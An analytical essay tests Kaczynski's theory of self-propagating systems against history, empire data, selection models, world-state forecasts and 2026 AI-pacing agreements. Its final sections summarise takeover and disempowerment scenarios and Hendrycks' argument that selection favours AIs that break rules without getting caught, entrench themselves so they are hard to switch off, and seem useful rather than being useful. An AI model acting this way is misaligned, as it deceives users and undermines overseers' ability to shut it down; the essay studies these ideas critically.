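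That was also the millennium in which Persia set up its mounted relays. Peoples who acquired horses usually used them for both war and messages, so it is difficult to tell which use made their states larger. Kaczynski's Plains Indians present the same difficulty, because they hunted and fought on horseback as well as travelling. If faster messages were the main cause, rulers with good relays but few cavalry should have built empires as large as those of mounted conquerors. The Incas come closest to this case. They ruled a large area without horses, but it was less than a tenth of the area the Mongols held.

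War could also explain where empires formed. P2P Foundation's *Formation of Large Empires* reproduces the abstract of a 2009 article in which Turchin counted more than sixty states of at least a million square kilometres before 1800, with the greatest concentration in eastern Asia. He proposed that steppe herders united to raid or extort goods from farmers, farmers united to resist them, and each side's growth forced the other to grow. This process does not require transport to become faster, although horses gave the herders their advantage.

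Trouble inside states may also have mattered. *Repeated Demographic-Structural Crises Propel the Spread of Large-scale Agrarian States* (Bennett, 2016) simulates farming empires that suffer recurrent crises as their populations grow and their elites compete for power. In the model, these crises help large states spread to new regions. A crisis of this kind can break up an empire that is still well within the limit of its communications, whereas Kaczynski treated the break-up of empires as a sign that they had reached that limit.

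*Upward Sweeps of Empire and City Growth* distinguishes the ordinary rise and fall of large states from the rarer occasions when much larger ones appear. Faster transport more plausibly contributed to the rare jumps in size, such as the Persian Empire's, than to the ordinary cycle, because empires rose and fell many times while the means of travel stayed the same.

### Forecasts of a world state

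In 1978 the anthropologist Robert Carneiro made an argument close to Kaczynski's. He took the principle of competitive exclusion from ecology, which holds that two species that live in the same way in the same place cannot coexist indefinitely, because even a slight advantage will let one replace the other. Carneiro applied this to villages, chiefdoms and states, which compete for land and people. They should become fewer and larger over time, until only a single state is left if nothing stops the process.

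Taagepera reports Carneiro's estimate that the number of independent political units rose to about 600,000 around 1000 BC and has fallen since. Carneiro projected that it would reach one around the year 2300. About 200 states exist today. If the number kept falling at its average percentage rate since 1000 BC, it would not reach one until about the year 4000, so Carneiro's date depends on the decline getting faster.

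Other forecasts differ by many centuries. Raoul Naroll, another anthropologist, saw an even chance of a world state by 2200, while Louis Marano expected one around 3500. Taagepera's own curves reach a single state in about 3800 when based on land area and about 4300 when based on population, and he thought one highly unlikely to appear even briefly before 2600. He called all such extrapolations highly speculative. Naroll, for example, assumed in 1967 that there would always be at least one state as large as the Soviet Union, which broke up 24 years later. Taagepera also doubted that record areas would keep growing, because earlier record-holders had often annexed nearly empty land and there is now none left outside Antarctica. To set a new record, a state would have to gain territory from other states, by conquest or agreement.

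Carneiro returned to the subject in a 2004 issue of *Cross-Cultural Research*, where other anthropologists debated it. Robert Bates Graber proposed population pressure as the explanation instead. If states unite because growing populations run short of land, the trend should weaken as population growth slows, however good communications become. Paul Roscoe raised problems with forecasts based on counting "polities". A band of hunters and the United States each count as one, although they may have too little in common for a single curve to describe both.

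Competitive exclusion is also weaker than it first appears. Species with similar needs often coexist because they feed at different times, live in slightly different places or suffer from different diseases. States can also avoid exclusion in ways that no species can. Luxembourg has survived between France and Germany with the help of treaties, allies and neighbours who gain more from trading with it than from annexing it. Carneiro's principle would apply best where states want the same land, have no reason to cooperate and can conquer each other easily.

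### More states after 1945

The number of states has grown since 1945, even though governing from a distance has become easier than ever. The United Nations began that year with 51 members and now has 193. Some of the new members were already independent in 1945, but most emerged from colonial empires or from the Soviet Union and Yugoslavia.

*The Size of Nations* (2003), by the economists Alberto Alesina and Enrico Spolaore, argues that the best size for a country balances the advantages of being large against the disadvantages. A large country can spread the cost of an army, courts and embassies over more taxpayers, and it offers its companies a larger home market. But its people also differ more in language, religion and what they want from their government, so more of them will dislike its policies. When countries trade freely, a company in a small country can sell to the whole world,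 so people lose less by breaking away from a large country.

A similar calculation shows how much trade could matter. Suppose a government costs £4 billion a year whatever the population, so that in a country of *s* million people each pays £4,000/*s*. Suppose also that disagreements cost each person £10 a year for every million people in the country. The total cost per person, 4,000/*s* + 10*s*, is lowest when the country has 20 million people. If closed borders confine trade to the home market, and each extra million people in that market is worth £7.50 a year to each person, the net cost becomes 4,000/*s* + 2.5*s*, which is lowest at 40 million. Opening the borders gives people the same market whatever the size of their country, so the best size falls back to 20 million and the number of countries doubles.

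Cheap shipping and fast communication also make foreign trade easier. So the technology that allows a government to rule more territory also gives it less reason to want more. Kaczynski considered only how technology helps governments rule more territory. The theory does not explain every case, because colonies sought independence for political as well as economic reasons, and two world wars had weakened their rulers. Borders also do not automatically move to where they would suit people best. But the theory is enough to show that faster communication need not produce larger states.

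Kaczynski could reply that territory is the wrong measure. He spoke of groups whose operations span the globe, and a superpower can operate in countries it doesn't own. Marchetti and Ausubel measured American power by military bases instead of territory for the period after the country had filled its part of North America. They found one wave of about 150 bases that grew over 140 years and another of 85 that appeared within about eight years, both centred on 1940. Taagepera noted in 1978 that even small powers could by then strike anywhere in the world in fewer days than a pharaoh needed to send a message to his border guards. His examples were Israel's raid in Uganda and Cuba's intervention in Angola.

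This is a fair defence of Proposition 6, but accepting it means giving up the evidence for Proposition 5. Kaczynski inferred from the territories of tribes and empires that groups approach the limit of their communications. He needs other evidence for that inference unless territory measures reach, in which case the past century counts against him.

### Companies, religions and platforms

Companies might fit Kaczynski's argument better than states do, because they can expand without conquering anyone. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, estimated in 2018 that multinational companies produced nearly a third of the world's output and about half of its exports. Many have suppliers, factories or customers on every inhabited continent, which they could hardly coordinate without fast communication.

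But most large companies are less global than this suggests. The business scholars Alan Rugman and Alain Verbeke (2004) looked at where the world's 500 largest companies made their sales in 2001. Of the 380 that published the necessary figures, 320 sold mainly in their home region, where they made an average of 80 per cent of their sales. Rugman and Verbeke called a company global if it made at least a fifth of its sales in each of North America, Europe and Asia, but less than half in any one of them. Only nine qualified, including IBM, Coca-Cola and Nokia.

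These figures understate the reach of companies that manufacture worldwide but sell mostly at home, and Asia's growth since 2001 has probably changed the figures. But aircraft, container ships and the internet were all available by then, and most of the largest companies still did not have anything close to an even presence around the world. Proposition 5 is only that some groups will approach the limit. Nine companies are enough to satisfy it, but they are much weaker evidence that selection generally favours approaching the limit.

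Some organisations also reached across the world long before messages could cross it quickly. Dutch merchants founded the East India Company in 1602, and it soon had trading posts from the Persian Gulf to Japan, although a voyage from the Netherlands to its Asian headquarters took about eight months. By then the Catholic Church had clergy in Mexico, Peru, India, Japan and the Philippines, all under the authority of Rome. Like the Persian kings, both organisations managed by choosing deputies they trusted and letting them make decisions.

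These cases are a problem for Kaczynski because he accepted that some systems need faster communication than others. If eight months is fast enough for a trading company, global systems were already possible in 1602. If it is too slow, the company should not have lasted for nearly two centuries. Global systems therefore existed before the telegraph and the aeroplane, which made them more numerous and allowed closer control from the centre. The two inventions also allowed new kinds of organisation, such as banks that move money between continents within seconds.

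Online platforms come closest to what Kaczynski described. Facebook reached more than three billion monthly users within about twenty years, which no earlier organisation could have done. Distance hardly limits these platforms, since a message from California can reach Beijing in a fraction of a second, but governments restrict where they operate and how they handle data. China has blocked Facebook since 2009, and Google closed its search engine in mainland China in 2010 after refusing to keep censoring results. India banned the Chinese-owned video service TikTok in 2020. In 2023 Ireland's data regulator fined Meta, Facebook's parent company, €1.2 billion for sending European users' data to the United States.

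Governments restrict goods as well. In October 2022 the United States began requiring its companies to get a licence before selling China the most advanced computer chips and much of the equipment for making them, although ships and aircraft could still deliver these goods as quickly as before.

Kaczynski called transport and communication the only "consistent" limit, and he could fairly say that legal barriers are inconsistent, because they vary from country to country and governments often lift them. But he also called transport and communication the most important limit. For a company that can already send data anywhere, a law that closes a market of more than a billion people matters far more than faster cables.

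### Scale, networks and deliberate expansion

Selection is only one possible explanation for organisations that span the globe. Another is economies of scale. A program that costs £1 billion to develop costs £100 per customer if ten million people use it, and £1 per customer if a billion do. Selection may still play a part, since companies with wide reach might use this advantage to drive out those without it. But a company that foresees the advantage can also expand before any rival has failed, so its growth need not be the result of selection.

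Network effects work differently. A messaging service becomes more useful as more people join it. If one service has 60 million users and another has 40 million, a newcomer can contact 50% more people on the larger one, and will probably choose it even if the smaller one is better designed. The larger service therefore keeps extending its lead, which it may have gained only by launching earlier. It needs no trait that would have made it win from an equal start. This is not selection in Lewontin's sense, because luck can create the lead and the network then preserves it.

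Network effects can also favour a national service over a global one. Most people send most of their messages to others who speak their language and live in their country, so a service that everyone in Japan uses may be more useful there than one with ten times as many users elsewhere. Line has long been the leading messaging service in Japan, and KakaoTalk in South Korea, although WhatsApp has far more users worldwide than either.

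Deliberate expansion may explain more global companies than either of these. Coca-Cola left India in 1977 rather than accept the government's terms for foreign companies, and returned in 1993 after India had opened its economy. Its reach shrank and grew again because of decisions by the Indian government and the company, not changes in the speed of transport or communication, and no local rival had to fail first. In Price's equation, such changes belong to the transmission term.

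Competition still tests such decisions. The American retailer Walmart entered Germany in 1997, lost money competing against cheaper German chains with far less reach, and sold its shops there in 2006. But it kept its other foreign businesses and remained the largest retailer in the world. Competition had reduced the company's reach without removing it from the population.

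## What happens to selection when only a few global systems, or one, remain?

If selection did produce global systems, it would then have far fewer competitors to act on. Kaczynski expected dozens or hundreds of contenders, whereas a mammal species has nearly always had millions of members in each generation. He therefore thought that selection would do little to make the global systems better at surviving.

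### Luck among a few giants

In an appendix, Kaczynski illustrated the point by comparing private firms with government agencies. A badly run firm goes bankrupt, but a government usually reforms a failing agency or gives it enough money to keep going. He argued that governments themselves undergo only limited selection, because nations are far fewer than firms and rarely appear or disappear. He assumed that agencies are inefficient and offered no measurements. His account of firms is also doubtful, since Dosi and colleagues found that productivity grows mainly because firms improve, and much less because better firms displace worse ones. The effect of small numbers on selection does not depend on this example, however.

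The Australian statistician Patrick Moran published a simple model of it in 1958. A population has *N* members. At each step one of them makes a copy of itself, with fitter members more likely to do so, and the copy takes the place of a member at random. Eventually one type takes over the whole population. If a single newcomer has fitness *r*, and everyone else has fitness 1, the probability that the newcomer's type takes over is

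P = (1 − 1/r) / (1 − 1/rᴺ)

When *r* is exactly 1, the newcomer has no advantage and its chance is simply 1/*N*.

| Members (*N*) | 5% fitter (*r* = 1.05) | Equally fit (*r* = 1) | 5% less fit (*r* = 0.95) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 7.6% | 5% | 2.9% |
| 200 | 4.8% | 0.5% | about 1 in 540,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.8% | 1 in a million | practically zero |

Among 20 members, a newcomer that is 5 per cent fitter than the rest takes over 7.6 per cent of the time, compared with 5 per cent if it had no advantage. Among a million, the same advantage raises its chance from one in a million to 4.8 per cent, an increase of nearly 50,000 times. Harmful types also take over more easily in small populations. Among 20 members, a newcomer that is 5 per cent less fit takes over more than a third as often as one that is 5 per cent fitter, while among 200 it almost never does. Kaczynski's pessimism therefore fits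 a population of "dozens" but not one of "hundreds".

Small populations also produce fewer new types. If each member produces a useful innovation once in a thousand generations, 20 members produce one every 50 generations. About one in thirteen of these takes over, so the population improves once in roughly 650 generations, or nearly 20,000 years if a generation of global systems lasted thirty years. A population of a million would produce a thousand innovations in every generation, and about 48 of them would eventually take over if they did not interfere with one another.

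Moran's model leaves out most of the ways organisations differ from bacteria. Its population size is fixed, so no system can absorb another, split in two or face a new entrant. Its members cannot plan or copy a rival's methods. Even in the model, a small population does not prevent selection when the advantage is large. In a population of 20, a type that starts with one member and is twice as fit as the rest has about a 50% chance of taking over. The model also ignores what happens inside each system, where selection may act on thousands of branches, departments and routines. That could make a global system more efficient, but it could also favour departments that are good at winning budgets and little else.

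Weak selection among a few giants is also a problem for Kaczynski's argument. He expected global systems to neglect the long term because selection eliminates those that hold back. But if selection is too weak to make the giants prudent, it may also be too weak to eliminate one that is already prudent. A cautious system with a 5 per cent disadvantage could easily outlast many of its 19 rivals by luck. Kaczynski could reply that recklessness brings a much larger advantage than that, or that the giants acquired their habits earlier, when they were competing with thousands of smaller rivals. Both replies are reasonable, but they are claims about how real organisations behave, which the theory of selection cannot establish.

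### One planet and no rivals

Biologists have argued about a similar problem on a larger scale. In the 1970s the chemist James Lovelock and the microbiologist Lynn Margulis proposed that living things keep the Earth suitable for life, for example by regulating the gases in its atmosphere. They called this system Gaia. In *The Extended Phenotype* (1982), Richard Dawkins objected that natural selection could not have produced it. Mammals regulate their temperature well because those that did it badly left fewer descendants. Planets could evolve in the same way only if there were many of them, most of them dead, and the living ones seeded others, but the Earth has no such rivals and no offspring.

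W. Ford Doolittle, a molecular biologist, had made much the same objection in 1981 but later found a partial answer in persistence. His *Natural selection through survival alone, and the possibility of Gaia* (2014) argues that the longer something lasts, the more time it has to acquire further traits that help it last, so the survivors become sturdier as their number falls, even if they never reproduce. This process still works best with many entities at the start. The long survival of life on a single planet has a simpler explanation. People could only have evolved where life had lasted a very long time, so they would find themselves on such a planet even if life there had survived by luck.

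In *Selection for Gaia across Multiple Scales* (2018), Lenton, Daines and colleagues describe another process, sequential selection, which needs only one planet. Life and its surroundings settle into some arrangement. If living things destabilise it, it collapses, and the survivors become part of a new one. This repeats until a stable arrangement forms, so the planet spends most of its history in arrangements that last.

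A world order could become stable in the same way, as long as each collapse leaves enough people and resources to build a new one. If one in twenty possible world orders is stable, and *q* is the chance that a collapse is final, the probability of ever reaching a stable order is 0.05/(1 − 0.95(1 − *q*)). That is 84 per cent if one collapse in a hundred is final, 34 per cent if one in ten is, and less than 10 per cent if half are.

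Kaczynski in effect expected *q* to be high. When a small kingdom fails, selection continues among the others elsewhere. But he argued that the failure of a global system disrupts the whole world, so after only a few failures none of the larger or more complex systems would be left. Whether he is right depends on how much damage a global collapse would do, and that depends more on technology and ecology than on selection.

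### Coupling, factions and challengers

Competition could also end, either because one global system defeats all the others or because several agree to stop fighting. Kaczynski doubted that rivals would reach such an agreement or keep it, but he assumed it for the sake of argument. He gave three reasons why the resulting "world peace" would not last: the world would still be tightly coupled, the victors would split into factions, and new challengers would arise.

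Engineers deal with tight coupling by building barriers that stop a fault in one part of a system from spreading to the rest. Kaczynski accepted that this might work for a chemical factory or a banking system. He thought that doing it for the whole world would take a detailed plan for everyone's political and economic development, and that nobody could carry out such a plan.

But barriers often go up without any such plan. Texas has its own electricity grid, partly because its power companies wanted to avoid federal regulation. The blackout that hit about 50 million people in the north-eastern United States and Canada in August 2003 did not reach it. The same isolation hurt Texas in February 2021, when extreme cold shut down many of its power stations and it could import very little electricity. Barriers exchange one risk for another, so Kaczynski was right not to expect them to make the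 world safe. However, a tightly coupled world could break down even if nobody in it were competing, so the danger of breakdown does not show that competition would return.

Kaczynski argued that the parts of a global system put their quarrels aside while it has dangerous rivals, but have less reason to once the rivals have gone. He quoted Benjamin Franklin's remark that a party breaks into divisions as soon as it has "gained its general point", and gave four historical examples. The Roman Republic fell into internal conflict after its major wars ended in about 130 BC. Mexicans united to defeat a Spanish landing around 1829, then turned on one another. The American states began quarrelling over tariffs after they won independence in 1783. British and American military chiefs had rarely disagreed on a major issue, but they disagreed constantly from the summer of 1944, when Germany was clearly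 losing.

Rome and Mexico fit Kaczynski's argument well, since both went through decades of coups or civil wars. The American states, however, responded to their quarrels by adopting a new constitution, which came into force within six years of the peace. The Allies argued bitterly about whether to land in the south of France, but they landed there that August and won the war together. Losing an enemy seems to make conflict more likely, but the institutions a group has, or can create, help determine whether the conflict becomes destructive. Kaczynski also chose four cases in which dissension followed victory, but to test his idea he would have had to look for victories that dissension did not follow.

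Kaczynski expected new challengers to evolve ways to hide from the dominant systems or resist them. He mentioned drug cartels, terrorists and hackers, but thought legal challengers probably mattered more, such as new corporations and religious movements, or bureaucracies and armies that come to dominate the governments that created them. Non-human challengers include bacteria that have evolved resistance to antibiotics and the "killer bees" that escaped from a research facility in Brazil and have spread across much of South America and into the United States.

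Moran's model supports him. Some bacteria divide in less than an hour, and a single patient may carry billions of them, while the governments and companies that try to control them are few and slow. Selection therefore works much better among small challengers than among the large systems they threaten. But a challenger can survive without taking over. Resistant infections kill more than a million people a year but have not overthrown a government, and Mexico's cartels have fought and corrupted the state for decades without replacing it.

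Kaczynski's arguments about challengers and factions are also in some tension. If new challengers keep appearing, a dominant system always has enemies, and by his reasoning enemies hold a group together. States that agree on little else have cooperated for centuries against pirates. Peace would fail if the challengers were too weak to unite anyone or strong enough to win, but the range in between is wide, and he did not explain why their strength would not stay within it.

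### The cells of a mammal

Kaczynski considered at length the objection that the parts of a world system might work together as a mammal's cells do. A mammal has a vast number of cells, each a self-propagating system, yet they don't compete destructively unless the animal gets cancer. They don't need an outside enemy to keep them working together.

He replied that selection took hundreds of millions of years to make cells so cooperative. An animal lineage that has survived for a thousand generations has passed tests of every length from one generation to a thousand. Lineages that did well for a while and then failed have disappeared. Selection could therefore favour the long term as well as the short, but only because there were millions of animals in each generation and the failure of one did not endanger the rest. Neither condition would hold for global systems.

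In cancer, a cell that ignores the limits on its growth leaves more descendants than its neighbours, and so do those descendants, until they kill the animal they all depend on. Much the same happened to the forest kingdoms. Mammals have many defences against cancer, including a mechanism that makes damaged cells destroy themselves, yet about one person in five still develops it at some point.

In *The Major Transitions in Evolution* (1995), John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry included the origin of animals among the transitions in which things that once reproduced independently became parts of a larger whole. The parts could eventually leave descendants only by helping the whole reproduce. Free-living bacteria became the energy-producing parts of complex cells, single cells became animals and plants, and solitary insects formed colonies.

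West, Fisher and colleagues (2015) argue in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality* that such transitions require almost no conflict of interest within the group. A mammal's cells meet this condition because they come from one fertilised egg and share nearly all their genes. A skin cell's genes therefore benefit from the animal's offspring as much as an egg cell's do. Nations or corporations that joined a single system would have no comparable stake in one another's success.

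Policing can make up for part of the difference. Honeybee workers are less closely related than the cells of a body, and some lay eggs. Francis Ratnieks and Kirk Visscher found in *Worker policing in the honeybee* (1989) that other workers eat nearly all of these eggs, so a worker gains little by laying them. A world system could police its members too, but policing among bees evolved while colonies were competing with each other, and a world system would have no competitors.

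Kaczynski was probably wrong to stress the hundreds of millions of years. In *Experimental evolution of multicellularity* (2012), Ratcliff, Denison and colleagues grew single-celled yeast in tubes and repeatedly kept only the yeast that sank fastest. Within 60 days the yeast had formed clusters of cells that grew, divided and competed as units. In some clusters more cells died, which created weak points where the cluster could split into offspring. So the first steps towards a many-celled organism can be quick. But each tube held an enormous number of competing cells and clusters, so the experiment supports his point about the number of competitors.

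People can also design safeguards without waiting for selection. The Swiss cantons fought a short civil war in 1847, adopted a federal constitution the next year and have not fought one another since. Powerful neighbours helped keep them together, but they did not need millions of earlier federations to fail first. Kaczynski ruled out a worldwide design because he thought nobody could rationally control the development of a society. That may be true of a plan for the whole economy, but a ban on war between members, with a force strong enough to uphold it, is a much more modest plan.

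### Could a single power last?

The philosopher Nick Bostrom used the term "singleton" for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. In *What is a Singleton?* (2006), he wrote that this agency must be able to prevent any threat to its own supremacy, from inside or outside, and to control the main features of its domain, such as taxation. A singleton could be a dictatorship, a democratic world republic or a dominant AI.

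In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), Bostrom also worried about where unrestrained competition would lead. He imagined a world in which people can copy minds, and copies that do nothing but work crowd out those that spend time on love, humour or art. Unlike Kaczynski, who expected unity to fail, Bostrom thought it was the only way to control evolution. A singleton could tax ways of life that spread at the expense of what people value, and support the others. Separate states could not sustain this policy, because any state that refused to take part would gain an advantage. Selection would continue among the firms, customs and perhaps minds inside a singleton, but the agency at the top could change which ones selection favoured.

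This explains why people might want a singleton, but not why one would arise or last. In *Why a World State is Inevitable* (2003), the political scientist Alexander Wendt tried to explain both. He argued that people and states struggle for recognition as equals, and that increasingly destructive weapons make refusing it too dangerous. Each partial solution, such as an alliance for collective security, leaves someone without full recognition, so it is unstable. The process ends only when a world state holds a monopoly on organised violence, which he guessed would take one or two centuries.

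Wendt considered a problem similar to Kaczynski's, that a world state would have no outsiders to define itself against. He answered that it could define itself against its own violent past, as West Germany did after 1945. He also thought that groups with full recognition would have no reason to break away. But memories of war fade, and factions fight over land and money as well as recognition. His theory gives better reasons for forming a world state than for expecting it to last.

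Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue in *AGI and Lock-In* (2022) that AI with human-level abilities would make it possible to build an institution that pursued the same goals for millions of years, and plausibly trillions. Human regimes change because rulers die, successors disagree and officials disobey. AI systems need not age, and computers can store an exact description of an institution's goals in many places and correct any copy that differs from the rest.

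Correction can make permanent errors very rare. Suppose each stored digit has a one-in-a-million chance of changing in any year. A digit with only one copy will probably change within a million years. If a computer keeps three copies and restores the majority version every year, an error can become permanent only when two copies change in the same year. The chance of that is about three in a million million per year, or three in a million over the whole period.

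Selection needs variation, so if an institution corrected every departure from its goals, selection among its parts would have nothing to act on. Factions could not form around new aims, because no part would have any. This would be a much more complete answer to Kaczynski than a world state that relied only on its citizens' memory of war.

Kaczynski had considered something similar, a supercomputer with permanently fixed values. He argued that precise rules would give absurd results in unforeseen cases, while vague ones would let the machine justify almost anything, just as American judges who apply the same legal test often reach opposite conclusions. Finnveden and his co-authors suggest preserving both the rules and minds that understand them, which the institution could restore to their original state and consult on hard cases. That might keep its decisions consistent, but it would not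 make them good.

Kaczynski also asked who would choose the values and how they would put such a machine in charge. *AGI and Lock-In* assumes that most of the world's economic and military powers would agree to set up the institution and let it defend itself. Kaczynski doubted that such an agreement would happen. If it did, the institution would itself be a global system, but it would survive through deliberate maintenance rather than selection.

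### Agreements to hold back

Kaczynski acknowledged one clear success among international agreements, the phase-out of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs). Manufacturers used these chemicals in refrigerators, air conditioners and spray cans, and scientists found that they were destroying the ozone layer, which shields living things from ultraviolet light. Governments agreed to cut production in the Montreal Protocol of 1987 and later agreed to end it. Kaczynski thought this was possible only because CFCs mattered little to the economy and had substitutes. Fossil fuels are central to every industrial economy, so he expected any agreement on them to do too little, too late.

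CFCs looked harder to give up before they were banned. Meadows (1990), an environmental scientist writing while governments were still negotiating, observed that they "pervade our lives" and would not be easy to do without. By then the European countries had agreed to phase them out completely, but others had agreed to cut their use by half at most. In a later column, Meadows quoted an angry reader of a motoring magazine who complained that coolant for car air conditioners had gone from $1 to $45 a pound. Kaczynski was writing after substitutes had become common, partly because the ban had given companies a reason to develop them.

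The terms of the treaty also mattered. Poorer countries had longer to comply and received money to help them. The treaty also banned members from trading in CFCs with non-members, and in *Environment and Statecraft* (2003) the economist Scott Barrett argued that this threat was a large part of why countries joined. Restraint need not be a disadvantage if the other members can punish countries that refuse it. If a country gains 3 when everyone keeps an agreement and 4 when it alone cheats, a penalty of 2 makes cheating unprofitable only if the chance of getting caught is more than one in two.

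Rivals have also agreed to give up important weapons. In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to destroy all their land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, and to let each other's inspectors visit their bases and factories. By 1991 they had destroyed 2,692 missiles. The agreement lasted until 2019, when the United States withdrew after accusing Russia of breaking it. Kaczynski was too pessimistic about what rivals can agree to, but his doubts about whether they will keep their agreements are harder to dismiss.

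### Pacing AI in 2026

Frontier AI, the most capable AI systems, resembles fossil fuels more than CFCs, because companies and governments see it as a source of wealth and military power and it has no obvious substitute. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, industry-wide coordination on the pace of progress, and cooperation between governments. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for its rivals. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026). Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, ETV Bharat reported in *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026).

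On 29 September President Trump and six technology companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, signed a voluntary White House accord. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026).

Evaluators and auditors do not limit how quickly a company may build a more powerful system. Kaczynski would have expected this, since rivals readily accept measures that put them at little disadvantage. But a company can safely hold back only if it can tell whether the others are holding back too, and evaluators and auditors could eventually provide that information.

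The United States and China agreed in late September to hold regular talks on AI and to set up a channel for warning each other about dangerous incidents. The White House did not say when the channel would start or which incidents would call for its use, according to InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026). In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the technology analyst Paul Triolo said each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents. Chris McGuire, a former American security official, thought the summit might already have achieved nearly as much as relations between the two countries allow. He said America is ahead, but China is close enough to believe it can catch up.

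The talks may go further against shared threats. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they could deal with AI agents that nobody can control and the spread of cyber and biological weapons to non-state groups, according to Yeni Şafak's *China hails US AI dialogue as pathway for global governance*. These are the kind of challengers Kaczynski described, and they are giving two rivals a reason to cooperate. *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state agency Sputnik, reports that in November Bessent added that he expected the two countries to share methods for testing advanced models before release.

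Trump and President Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Three days earlier, the US Commerce Department had restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers, according to *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) in Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper. Xi called for closer coordination on AI safety risks and said that AI must always remain under human control. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports an agreement on basic safeguards. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* mentions only a promise of greater cooperation on AI and says the meeting produced no major breakthrough.

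So far the two governments have agreed to talk and to warn each other, while competing as hard as before over chips. That is close to what Kaczynski's theory predicts, but small agreements can lead to larger ones. In June 1963, eight months after the Cuban missile crisis, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up a direct line between their leaders. In August they signed a treaty banning nuclear tests everywhere except underground, but both kept building nuclear weapons for more than twenty years.

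## Would the argument still hold for machines?

Kaczynski thought nothing in his argument relied on human nature, so in the second half of Proposition 6 he extended his claim to machines, as long as fast worldwide transport and communication remained available. In his 2011 essay, he likewise denied that the environmental damage he described depended on "any defect in human character".

Lewontin's three conditions are not specific to people either, and a program that copies itself could meet them. But Kaczynski's evidence for Proposition 5, which connects selection with reach, came from tribes and empires. Rulers expanded because they wanted land, taxes and soldiers. Machines might need none of these, or might get what they need without spreading. Applying the argument to machines therefore requires separate evidence that wide reach would help them.

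The need for computer hardware would give machines some reason to operate globally. A farming village can raise its next generation on local food, but no country can yet build the most advanced computers from its own resources. A Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, factories in Taiwan make most of those chips, and the raw materials come from several continents. Machines that had to replace their own hardware would have to operate across much of the world or trade with others. Trade would be enough, though, so many regional systems could survive without any becoming global.

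### People who cost more than machines

Kaczynski also predicted that the dominant systems would look after people only while it was to their advantage. Once machines surpassed human intelligence, people would be superfluous, and selection would favour systems that eliminated them, perhaps in stages to reduce the risk of rebellion. The machines would only have to be better than people at the technical decisions that keep the dominant systems going in the short term. They would not need to understand art or hold a conversation, because those skills would have no use in a world without people. Kaczynski saw cuts in pensions and unemployment benefits as an early sign that the systems would stop looking after people.

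The prediction has two steps, and the first is much easier to defend. Suppose two delivery companies each need the work of 1,000 people, at £30,000 a year each, and machines can do the same work for £10,000 each. The company that keeps its staff spends £20 million a year more than its rival and will probably have to follow or close. This explains why companies would dismiss people, but not why governments would let them starve. In OECD countries, public spending on pensions, health and benefits rose from roughly 15 per cent of GDP in 1980 to over 20 per cent by the early 2020s, and these countries include some of the most powerful in the world. Kaczynski could reply that they still needed their people as workers and soldiers. That is true, so their record is weak evidence of what would happen if they needed nobody.

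*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, argues that institutions serve people partly because they depend on them. Governments need taxpayers and soldiers, while companies need workers and customers, so people can influence them by striking, leaving or refusing to buy, as well as by voting. If AI takes over the work, institutions can ignore people's wishes more easily. This can happen without any AI seeking power, and each replacement may look sensible on its own. The losses of influence can also reinforce one another, as when companies that no longer need workers lobby a government that no longer needs workers' taxes.

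Kaczynski expected systems that discard people to defeat those that keep them. Kulveit and colleagues also stress competition, but in their account people could lose influence in every country at once without any country or company displacing another. Neither outcome requires global reach. A national government that drew its income from automated factories could neglect its citizens without reaching beyond its borders, so people's loss of influence would not confirm Proposition 6.

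### From Butler to Hendrycks

In June 1863, less than four years after *On the Origin of Species* was published, the English writer Samuel Butler applied Darwin's theory to machines in a letter to a New Zealand newspaper, The Press. The letter, "Darwin among the Machines", compared the development of small watches from bulky clocks with the descent of animals. Butler predicted that people would become to machines what horses and dogs are to people. He expected the machines to treat us kindly, since they could not exist without us, but he still urged his readers to destroy them all.

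Butler's machines relied on people to build them and to choose which kinds to improve. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), the American AI researcher Dan Hendrycks considered what would happen if people gradually lost that control. His argument has two premises: natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development, and it tends to produce selfish behaviour.

He supports the first premise by arguing that AIs will meet Lewontin's three conditions. Variation is likely because companies, armies and individuals will adapt AI agents to different jobs, which he thinks is more realistic than a single system leaping from incompetence to mastery of everything. The second condition, which he calls retention, requires only that each generation resemble the one before. AIs meet it because developers modify earlier versions, reuse their designs and training data, and imitate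 competitors. Finally, AIs differ in fitness because people copy and use some of them more than others.

He illustrates all three with web browsers. Google's Chrome gained users by adding features they wanted, while Microsoft's Internet Explorer became slow and incompatible with many websites. Microsoft eventually abandoned it for a new browser, Edge, built on the same technology as Chrome. The successful design had spread to a rival, even though neither browser had offspring in the ordinary sense.

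By "selfish", Hendrycks means behaviour that helps an AI's information spread at the expense of others, whether or not the AI intends anything. He compares it to lions that kill cubs fathered by other males. The lions are not wicked, but genes for sparing the cubs would leave fewer copies. He gives several reasons for thinking that selection would favour such traits in AIs:

- An agent told "don't get caught breaking the law" has more options than one told "don't break the law", so it will sometimes do better and never has to do worse.
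- When one AI is easy to switch off and another is entangled in a company's daily operations, the second is more likely to remain in use.
- Users reward an AI for seeming useful, which is not always the same as being useful, especially when it knows more than they do.

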